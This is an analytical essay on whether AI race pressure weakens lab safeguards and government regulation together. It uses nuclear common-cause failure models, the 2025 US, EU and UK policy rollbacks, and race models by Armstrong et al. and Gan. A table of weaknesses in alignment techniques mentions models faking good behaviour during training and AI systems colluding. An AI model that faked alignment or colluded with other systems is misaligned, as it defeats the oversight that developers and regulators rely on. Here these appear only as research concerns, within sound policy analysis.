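# Does the AI race weaken company safeguards and government regulation at the same time?

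## Why a shared cause matters when safeguards are meant to back each other up

Companies and governments both try to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, train them to refuse dangerous requests and test them before release. Many also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Governments can pass laws and set up regulators to enforce them. A plan for safe AI can rely on both kinds of safeguard, in the hope that each will catch what the other misses.

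Race pressure, the incentive to move faster because a rival may otherwise get ahead, can affect both company safeguards and government regulation. A lab that spends three more months on tests may lose customers and researchers to a lab that does not, and a government that slows its own labs may hand the lead to another state. Game theorists have built formal models of this incentive. If race pressure weakens company safeguards and regulation at the same time, the two together provide less safety than they appear to. People who study AI policy disagree about whether it does. It is easier to settle how much the answer matters, because nuclear engineers worked out decades ago how to calculate the risk that safeguards will fail together from a shared cause.

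### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means relying on several imperfect layers of protection, each a safeguard or a kind of safeguard, so that harm follows only if all of them fail. The nuclear industry has a highly developed version. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out five levels for a power reactor. Sound design and construction prevent faults. Control and surveillance systems catch abnormal operation, and engineered safety features deal with the accidents the designers foresaw. Accident management covers more severe conditions, and if radioactive material still escapes, an emergency response outside the plant limits the harm to the public. The scheme is still current, and the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) extends it to small modular reactors.

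Google DeepMind appeals to the idea of layered safeguards in its plans against misuse, and OpenAI lists it as a core principle, as Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

The value of layering safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, the probability that all of them fail is the product of their separate probabilities, so two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time. Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, which is far better than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. If the ten always fail on the same occasions, the probability of total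 failure is 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

Whether safeguards can back each other up depends almost entirely on their independence. The IAEA group calls independence "a key element" and singles out fires, floods and earthquakes, which can start an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run off one power supply. According to NEI Magazine, the engineered systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant held up remarkably well under stresses beyond their design, but the tsunami overwhelmed the layers of protection at the same time.

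Different AI systems can also make the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, who compared programs that twelve AI models wrote for 224 problems in five languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

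### Common-cause failure

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when two or more components fail at about the same time as a direct result of one shared cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 manual for analysts who calculate the risks of nuclear plants, uses the term this way. It treats cascades, in which one component's failure causes another to fail, separately, and analysts normally model those links explicitly. A common-cause failure requires both a root cause and a coupling mechanism that carries its effects to more than one component. For example, if two pumps share a room, one fire can disable both, and placing them in separate buildings removes that coupling.

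Anyone who blames the AI race for a common-cause failure has to show how the race affects both labs' and governments' decisions. It probably affects them differently, because labs are under direct pressure from rival labs, while legislatures are more likely to worry about rivalry between countries. The two rivalries act much like one cause if they intensify together. The case for a common cause is weaker if they don't, even if one rivalry weakens company safeguards and the other weakens regulation.

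The simplest way to put numbers on the problem is the beta-factor model, the first that analysts applied to common-cause events in practical risk studies. Let p be the probability that a given layer fails, and β the share of those failures that come from a shared cause. The model assumes that the shared cause, when it strikes, takes out every layer. Each layer then fails from the shared cause with probability βp and on its own account with probability (1 − β)p. Two layers both fail if the shared cause strikes or if two separate failures happen to coincide, which gives a probability of about

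βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each layer fails 10% of the time (p = 10%) and no failures are shared (β = 0), both layers fail together 1% of the time, as under independence. That rises to 1.8% if a tenth of failures are shared, about 5.3% if half are, and 10% if all are. Shared failures matter more as the layers get better, because the shared term shrinks in proportion to p while the other term shrinks with p squared. If each layer fails 1% of the time, sharing a tenth of failures makes joint failure nearly eleven times as likely as under independence.

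Nuclear analysts estimate such parameters from records of real failures. Even they have trouble, because common-cause failures are rare. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes an international effort to share the data. The model suits groups of similar components, such as identical pumps. Any β for a company policy and a statute would be a guess, because the two are not very similar and AI policy has no comparable record of failures.

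### An illustration with invented numbers

Race pressure is unlikely to make both a company policy and a law fail every time it rises. A closer match is what the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual calls a nonlethal shock, an event that reaches all the components at once and gives each a separate chance of failing. Suppose the race is intense 20% of the time, and company safeguards and regulation are both much more likely to fail in those periods. The figures below are purely illustrative.

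| | Share of the time | Each layer fails | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense race | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| Calmer periods | 80% | 2.5% | 0.0625% |
| Overall | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Someone who studied each layer separately would find that it fails 10% of the time, multiply the two rates, and expect both layers to fail together 1% of the time. They actually fail together more than three times as often, and over 98% of those joint failures happen in the intense periods. (The beta-factor model gives the same result with β at about 0.27.) The example holds each layer's average failure rate at 10% to isolate the effect of timing. Race pressure would do more damage than this comparison suggests because it also raises that average. If the race never became intense, both layers would fail together only 0.0625% of the time.

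With the same numbers, if a third layer responded to the race exactly as the other two do, all three would fail together 1.28% of the time. If the third layer also failed 10% of the time but was unaffected by the race, all three would fail together 0.33% of the time. An unaffected third layer could fail as often as 39% of the time and still reduce joint failures as much as one that responds to the race. Dung and Mai make this point in general terms when they advise researchers to favour techniques that fail for unusual reasons, often even over techniques that fail less.

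The risk that both layers fail together depends on whether the race weakens or strengthens each one. If an intense race weakened company safeguards but frightened governments into stricter enforcement, each layer would tend to be stronger when the other was weaker. Suppose regulation fails 2% of the time in intense periods and 12% otherwise. It still fails 10% of the time overall, but both layers fail together only 0.4% of the time, less often than if their failures were independent.

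### What overlaps among technical safeguards

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses among seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. In a variant, another AI system rates the answers against written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing its own goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker systems, and the combined result trains a stronger one.

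For each technique they asked whether any of seven conditions could defeat it:

| Condition | Techniques exposed to it |
|---|---|
| Developers will not bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
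| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Narrow training, for example on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

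The two feedback methods and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap, fit easily into current training, and share almost all their weaknesses. A lab that combines these three therefore gets much less protection than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, since only the last condition in the table defeats both, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system. Scientist AI and iterated amplification are vulnerable to fewer of the conditions, but they are expensive, and Dung and Mai expect private frontier labs to avoid them for fear of falling behind. If they are right, race pressure does harm before any safeguard is tested, by steering labs towards techniques that tend to fail together.

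Dung and Mai base these judgements on their reading of the literature and call them exploratory. Some are debatable. For instance, they list iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion in their table, but acknowledge in the text that both may occur. A shared weakness is also not a measured correlation, since two techniques can both be vulnerable to deception without failing at the same time. The study covers only technical methods that shape a model through training or design. It excludes monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so it cannot show whether company safeguards and regulation fail together.

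*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to reduce correlated failure by spreading safeguards across different mechanisms, AI models and organisations. That should help against a flaw in one model or method, but it would help less against race pressure, which can affect many organisations at once.

### When institutions are the layers

After Fukushima, nuclear experts began to apply the same reasoning to institutions. The IAEA's 2017 report *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* treats the industry, the regulator and the stakeholders (the public, the press, parliament and others) as three layers that should be independent of one another and free of common-cause failures. Japan had an advanced nuclear industry and an experienced regulator, and international reviewers had examined its regulatory system in 2007. But organisations on every side shared the belief that the plants were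 safe, and this common cause meant they tended not to challenge the level of safety. A belief that a rival is about to pull ahead might affect labs and governments in a similar way, whether or not it was true.

The report also acknowledges that independent institutions still influence each other. How a regulator does its job affects companies' safety culture, and how companies respond affects the regulator's decisions. A failure on either side could therefore lead to a failure on the other, in addition to the effects of any common cause.

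Competition has affected several layers of safety oversight before, in shipping. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) uses investigations of tanker and ferry accidents to map conflicts among the bodies responsible for safety at sea. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition neutralised both the insurers and the national administrations that should have restrained shipowners. The owners also influenced the classification societies, which set and check standards for ships, and neither group kept legislators adequately informed. The case shows that market pressure can weaken a company's precautions and outside oversight in the same period, although shipping is quite different from AI and a map of conflicts does not measure how much of the harm came from competition.

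### Loosening and failure

A safeguard loosens when someone removes it, narrows it, delays it or makes it voluntary. For example, a lab loosens a safeguard when it drops a test from its safety framework, and a legislature does so when it postpones a law by a year. A safeguard fails when it does not stop the harm it is meant to stop. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual makes a similar distinction for equipment. A pump that delivers less than full flow, but still enough, is degraded, while a pump that cannot do its job has failed. Loosening a safeguard makes failure more likely, though the increase may be large or very small.

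The public record of AI policy mostly shows whether company safeguards and government regulation were loosened or tightened. Evidence that both layers loosened in the same year would support a common cause, but it would not show how much more likely a joint failure had become. The result in the illustration above depends entirely on the step from 2.5% to 40%, and nobody knows how large that step is for real safeguards.

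It would still be a mistake to wait for failures. Rasmussen observed that when a system has several defences, breaching one has no immediate visible effect, so people may not notice. Each decision-maker is trying to save money or time, and whether a given shortcut is safe depends on what people in other departments or organisations have already given up. He concluded that under steady cost pressure the defences are likely to degenerate systematically. He traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium to choices of this kind about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, made at different times by people who could not see how they combined. The IAEA group's rule for nuclear plants is that having several elements of defence does not justify running a plant when one is missing.

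### Four ways to the same outcome

Suppose that within two years a lab weakens its safety framework and its government abandons a planned law. These events could have come about in at least four ways.

- Race pressure loosens both layers. The lab fears a rival lab, the government fears a rival country, and neither needs to have influenced the other. This is a common cause in the engineers' sense.
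- Weaker rules loosen company safeguards. The lab ran certain tests because the law required them, or because it expected the law to do so soon, and it stops when the obligation goes away. This is a cascade from government to company.
- Companies loosen the rules. Labs lobby against the law and win, and the cascade runs from company to government. Race pressure may be their motive, but a company without a single rival might also prefer to avoid the cost of compliance.
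- Something else moves regulation separately. A new government takes office with a general dislike of regulation, while the lab changes its framework for reasons of its own. The two events merely coincide.

In shipping, competition weakened national administrations while the industry also lobbied legislators directly. These two causes can occur together, but they need different remedies. If race pressure weakens both company safeguards and government regulation, repairing only one leaves it exposed when the pressure next rises. A better remedy is a common limit that binds every competitor at once, so that nobody falls behind by obeying it. The limit has to apply at the level where the pressure arises, because a national law that binds every lab in the country can still leave the government worried about labs abroad.

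If the rules weakened first, no treaty is needed, and restoring the domestic law should also restore much of the company's own effort. If lobbying was the cause, an agreement with a rival country would not address it, and limits on corporate influence over lawmakers would probably help more. If a change of government was the cause, another election may undo the change, and until then the company's safeguards still provide independent protection, provided the lab keeps them.

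Timing and comparison can help somewhat to tell the histories apart. If a lab was responding to race pressure, it would weaken its safeguards when a competitor pulled ahead, even where the law had not changed. If it was only following the law, it would change its safeguards after the law changed or after it became clear that a proposed law would not pass, and labs that still faced strict rules elsewhere would keep their safeguards in place. Lobbying leaves evidence in spending, meetings and draft texts. A party that opposes regulation in general would also loosen rules in industries with no obvious foreign rival.

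## How governments moved from AI safety to speed in 2025

In 2025 the United States revoked an order that bound AI developers, and the House of Representatives voted to suspend state AI laws for ten years. Summits that began with a focus on safety turned to investment, and the European Union moved to postpone parts of its main AI law. Some of these steps changed what companies had to do, while others changed only the name of an institute or the tone of an official statement. Knowing what governments loosened helps in judging whether race pressure, lobbying or a change of government was the cause.

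### What the United States required in 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only where the president already has the legal power to do so. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry for national defence. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The term means a broadly capable model that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

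These companies had to tell the government about:

- current and planned training, and how they protected it against attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether a model could copy itself.

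The order also set provisional thresholds for reporting. The duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing power. A cluster of that size running at full capacity would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about eleven and a half days. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

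This duty was fairly light. Developers did not need a licence, and they could release a model even if it did badly in tests. Before the NIST guidance arrived, a company had to share any tests it had run but was not required to run them. The order's main value as a safeguard was that officials would learn about a dangerous model from its developer rather than from the news. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed adding the duty to the Commerce Department's regulations, but the rule had not been finalised when Biden left office.

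### The rescission and Executive Order 14179

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. He did so through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda at once. Its stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and overregulation in general, and do not mention AI. A White House letter to the Speaker of the House in March 2025 confirms that this order revoked Biden's, although many accounts credit a separate AI order that Trump signed three days later.

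The later order, Executive Order 14179, dealt with the actions agencies had taken under Biden's 2023 order. Its text, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Three presidential advisers had to review all of these actions and identify any that might obstruct that policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the identified actions as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI, and the advisers had 180 days to produce an action plan.

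The White House gave a reason specific to AI with this second order. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), it called Biden's requirements unnecessarily burdensome and argued that they would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership. The government therefore gave two sets of reasons for the same act within three days, one about the previous administration's politics in general and one about leadership in AI. These reasons suggest different explanations for why it acted.

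The revocation ended the reporting duty, and the new administration did not replace it with another mandatory one. In June 2026 a further order, also in the Federal Register, directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models. Biden's 2023 order had also called for a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, to make it harder to build a pathogen. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) describes the resulting 2024 framework as still applying to recipients of federal life-sciences funding.

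### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. It makes 103 recommendations to federal agencies and did not by itself change any company's legal duties. The copy in the policy archive AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), objects that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a complaint more about what might follow from the order than about what it required.

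Several of the plan's recommendations aim to loosen existing rules. Agencies should identify and repeal regulations that unnecessarily hinder AI, with input from businesses. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, should review investigations opened under Biden and try to modify or set aside past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. Agencies that fund AI projects should consider a state's AI laws and limit funding if those laws might make it less effective. Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, though the plan does not define either phrase. NIST should remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks.

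Other recommendations in the plan would strengthen safeguards. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and proposes a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, work with the labs to test frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. For synthetic DNA, it calls for enforcement to replace the existing framework's reliance on suppliers' own attestations. It also recommends tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

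By August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center had counted seven recommendations as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress in its audit, and could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. CAISI had published evaluations of Chinese models, one of them jointly with its British counterpart, but the stricter rules on synthetic DNA had not appeared. Some of the work may be secret, but judging by the public record, the administration had done more to test models than to impose new duties.

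### The ten-year moratorium on state laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so most of its AI rules come from the states. State lawmakers filed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and by June 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted or enacted at least 75 measures, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). Many deal with harms from AI in particular areas, such as health care, hiring or elections, and few concern the catastrophic risks that frontier labs test for.

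House Republicans included a ban on enforcing state AI laws in a large tax and spending bill. The version the House passed on May 22, 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted laws that make AI easier to deploy and, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP noted, laws that impose criminal penalties. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would stifle innovation and help China. Senator Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter in the Senate, warned that such a patchwork could make America "lose the AI race to China".

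The Senate was using a budget procedure that lets bills pass with a simple majority but restricts them to fiscal matters. Cruz's committee therefore turned the ban into a condition of federal funding. The June 5 draft would have denied states their share of a $42 billion broadband programme unless they stopped regulating AI. According to Insurance Journal (2025), a later draft only kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the redraft still put the whole $42 billion at risk.

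On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, voting to keep it. The full text of the amendment, by the Republican Marsha Blackburn and Cantwell, is "Strike section 40012," according to the U.S. Senate papers. Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on July 4, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, which also reports the 99 to 1 vote.

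Neither chamber's vote is a clean measure of support for state regulation. The House passed the whole budget bill by 215 to 214, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the AI section and would have voted no. In the Senate, even Cruz voted to strike the AI section after weeks of negotiation failed to produce a version that could pass. Opposition to the section was still broad. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side, it included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and both conservative and liberal think tanks. Every state AI law stayed in force.

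### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump then pursued much the same goal without Congress. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by claiming that American leadership in AI will promote national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". The administration again objected to a patchwork of state laws that companies would have to follow one by one.

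A president cannot repeal a state law. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law or action, normally requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with one of these or with the Constitution. The order therefore pressures states through lawsuits and funding. Officials must list state AI laws that the administration may want to challenge, and the Wilson Center reports that the Department of Justice set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 solely to fight such laws in court. States on the list also risk losing federal grants, including part of the broadband money that had featured in the Senate fight, even if no court rules against them.

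A lawsuit against a state AI law needs a legal ground for striking it down, which can be hard to find without a federal AI statute. Funding conditions don't require a ruling against the state law, but they work only on states that need the money, and they must stay within the terms on which Congress granted it. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard, which the order could not provide. The standard would preempt some state AI laws while leaving states in charge of matters such as child protection and zoning. Fights in the courts and in Congress followed.

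### From Bletchley to Paris and New Delhi

Governments had meanwhile been meeting at AI summits, whose declarations are not binding but show what leaders were willing to sign. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in Britain. They warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or by accident, and called for cooperation on testing and research.

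In May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a declaration in Seoul that treated innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety, so the shift in tone began before Trump returned to office. But Seoul also produced the most concrete promises of the summit series. Sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, to define the levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The pledge was voluntary, but outsiders could check the companies' conduct against it.

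The Paris meeting of February 2025 had a new name, the AI Action Summit. Its declaration dealt mainly with wider access to AI, its effects on work and its use of energy, and it mentioned safety without adding to the Seoul commitments. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, describes a summit dominated by economic opportunity, with twelve-figure investment announcements. The US vice president, JD Vance, used a speech there to criticise "hand-wringing about safety" and European technology rules, and to call for international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it. (Vance's case for lighter rules is a matter for later.)

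About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, apparently for different reasons. Washington published no detailed explanation. The closest thing to one is Vance's speech, in which he complained that governments worried too much about danger in general. A British government spokesperson said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions about national security. Taken at face value, this means Britain found the declaration too weak on one kind of danger. Some observers suspected that Britain was avoiding a split with Washington, but they were inferring its motive.

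The United States and more than 80 other countries signed the New Delhi Declaration at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The news site MeriTalk describes the declaration as favouring voluntary, industry-led measures. At the same summit, the US delegation rejected global governance of AI outright, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

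The Group of Seven rich democracies (G7) followed a similar path. In 2023 its Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which recommended testing models for biological threats and for the ability to copy themselves. The G7's Statement on AI for Prosperity, from the June 2025 summit in Canada, does not contain the word "safety". Kraus reads it as focused mainly on the strain on power grids and the risk that some people will miss out on the technology. Leaders did not withdraw the Hiroshima code, so the 2025 statement is evidence about their priorities but not about what developers had to do.

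### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States had both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced models. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus points out that this reversed a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented the change as a sharper focus on protecting citizens and said the institute's work would not otherwise change. That seems broadly right for catastrophic risks, since the institute kept those topics.

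The American institute became CAISI in June 2025, and its remit changed more. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with companies, but it must now also protect American technology from what the government considers burdensome foreign regulation. This new role might make it less willing to publish unfavourable results about American models. Its published evaluations don't show whether it has, because the ones in the Wilson Center's audit all concern Chinese models.

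Neither institute could block a release before 2025 or afterwards. In Britain, the government's delay in legislating mattered more. Ministers had promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, but they kept putting off the bill through 2025.

### Withdrawals and delays in the European Union

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its AI liability directive. The 2022 proposal would have helped people harmed by AI to sue by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among the member states and the European Parliament. The directive had never become law, so its withdrawal removed no existing duty, but it would have given companies a stronger incentive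 to take care.

The AI Act is a different case because it has been law since 2024. It regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is and sets separate rules for general-purpose models. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit, need risk management, documentation and human oversight. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In the first half of 2025, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause, and in November the Commission proposed one. It argued that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late and that simpler rules would help European competitiveness.

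The final version, which EU lawmakers agreed on in 2026, gives stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts, has until August 2028, a year later than before. The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025, so frontier labs gained much less from it than companies that sell hiring or credit software.

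### Removed, delayed, kept or reworded

Sorted by their legal effect, the steps look like this:

| Result | Step | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | US reporting duty from 2023 | Ended a binding duty on developers of the largest models |
| Removed | EU AI liability directive | None at once, as it was only a proposal |
| Delayed | EU duties for high-risk systems | Later by 12 to 16 months |
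| Delayed | UK bill on the most powerful models | No binding duty yet |
| Proposed for removal but kept | US state AI laws | Still in force, under threat from lawsuits and funding conditions |
| Wording only | Summit declarations and the G7 statement | None |
| Wording, with some change of remit | UK and US safety institutes | None, as cooperation was voluntary before and after |

The Action Plan does not fit any single row, because it recommended both fewer rules and more testing. The only binding duty on frontier labs in the table that governments abolished was the duty to report under Biden's order, which had never required a lab to delay a model or make it safer. The other steps mostly prevented new duties. If a lab weakened its own safeguards in 2025, those safeguards would rarely have been required by law the year before, but the lab might have weakened them because it no longer expected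 new rules.

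## The view that racing weakens company safeguards and regulation together

The common-cause explanation of the 2025 turn is that labs and governments were both reacting to rivals. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article, describes companies and countries as being in the same arms race, in which none of them can slow down alone.

### Why labs take less care when they compete

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

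A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams' safety levels form a Nash equilibrium, meaning each team picks the level that serves it best given what the others choose.

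Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. Taking slightly less care improves a team's chance of winning, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But it also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams therefore take less care when they have more competitors or more enmity, and more care when skill counts for much more than corner-cutting (a high μ). With μ = 2 and enmity at its maximum, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

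| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge increases the risk here, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own safety to stay ahead. Frontier labs can compare their models on public benchmarks, so they are probably closest to the bottom row. Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk for five fully informed teams from 67% to 45%.

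These results don't always hold. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. The model is also very simplified. Each team chooses once, the first AI settles everything, and a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival.

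### Gan's model of labs that share one danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule binding them all. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab splits its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Gan fixes safety research at 5%, so a lab chooses only its research share, the part used to make models more capable. A lab with a higher research share reaches the end of the period sooner.

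The danger at any moment follows this equation:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here λ is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, and F is capability, which runs from 0 to 1 over the takeoff. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model that capable in use, and it adds up month by month. The other term in the brackets is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, and it rises with the speed of progress, dF/dt. S is the stock of safety knowledge. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%.

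Slowing down therefore exposes labs to dangerous models for more months, but it also means they know more about safety by the time they reach the most dangerous ones. In the baseline, the benefit outweighs the added exposure. If safety research taught nothing, delay would only add exposure, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development. The rest of the results also depend on the assumption that extra time produces useful safety knowledge.

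Two forces make labs move faster when they race than they would under a common rule. The first is the hazard externality, the danger that a lab's speed creates for others and that the lab therefore leaves out of its decisions. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but each lab weighs only its own loss. The second is competition for a prize, commercial leadership, which Gan sets at half the industry's value. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of both rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

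Gan then works out how much safety a lab must gain before it will accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 percentage points in cumulative hazard (the monthly rates added up over the takeoff) is enough, because the only cost of delay is the wait for profits. A racing lab demands 8.3 points, 33 times as much. The wait accounts for 0.25 points of that, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. The results are as follows:

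| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only, no hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only, no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan attributes the 69-point gap between racing and a common rule to two forces, the contest and the hazard externality, and the contest's share depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for 39%, and the average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger in effect gives every benefit of speed, including the prize, three times its proper weight. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%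 instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 69% when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, with an average of 44%.

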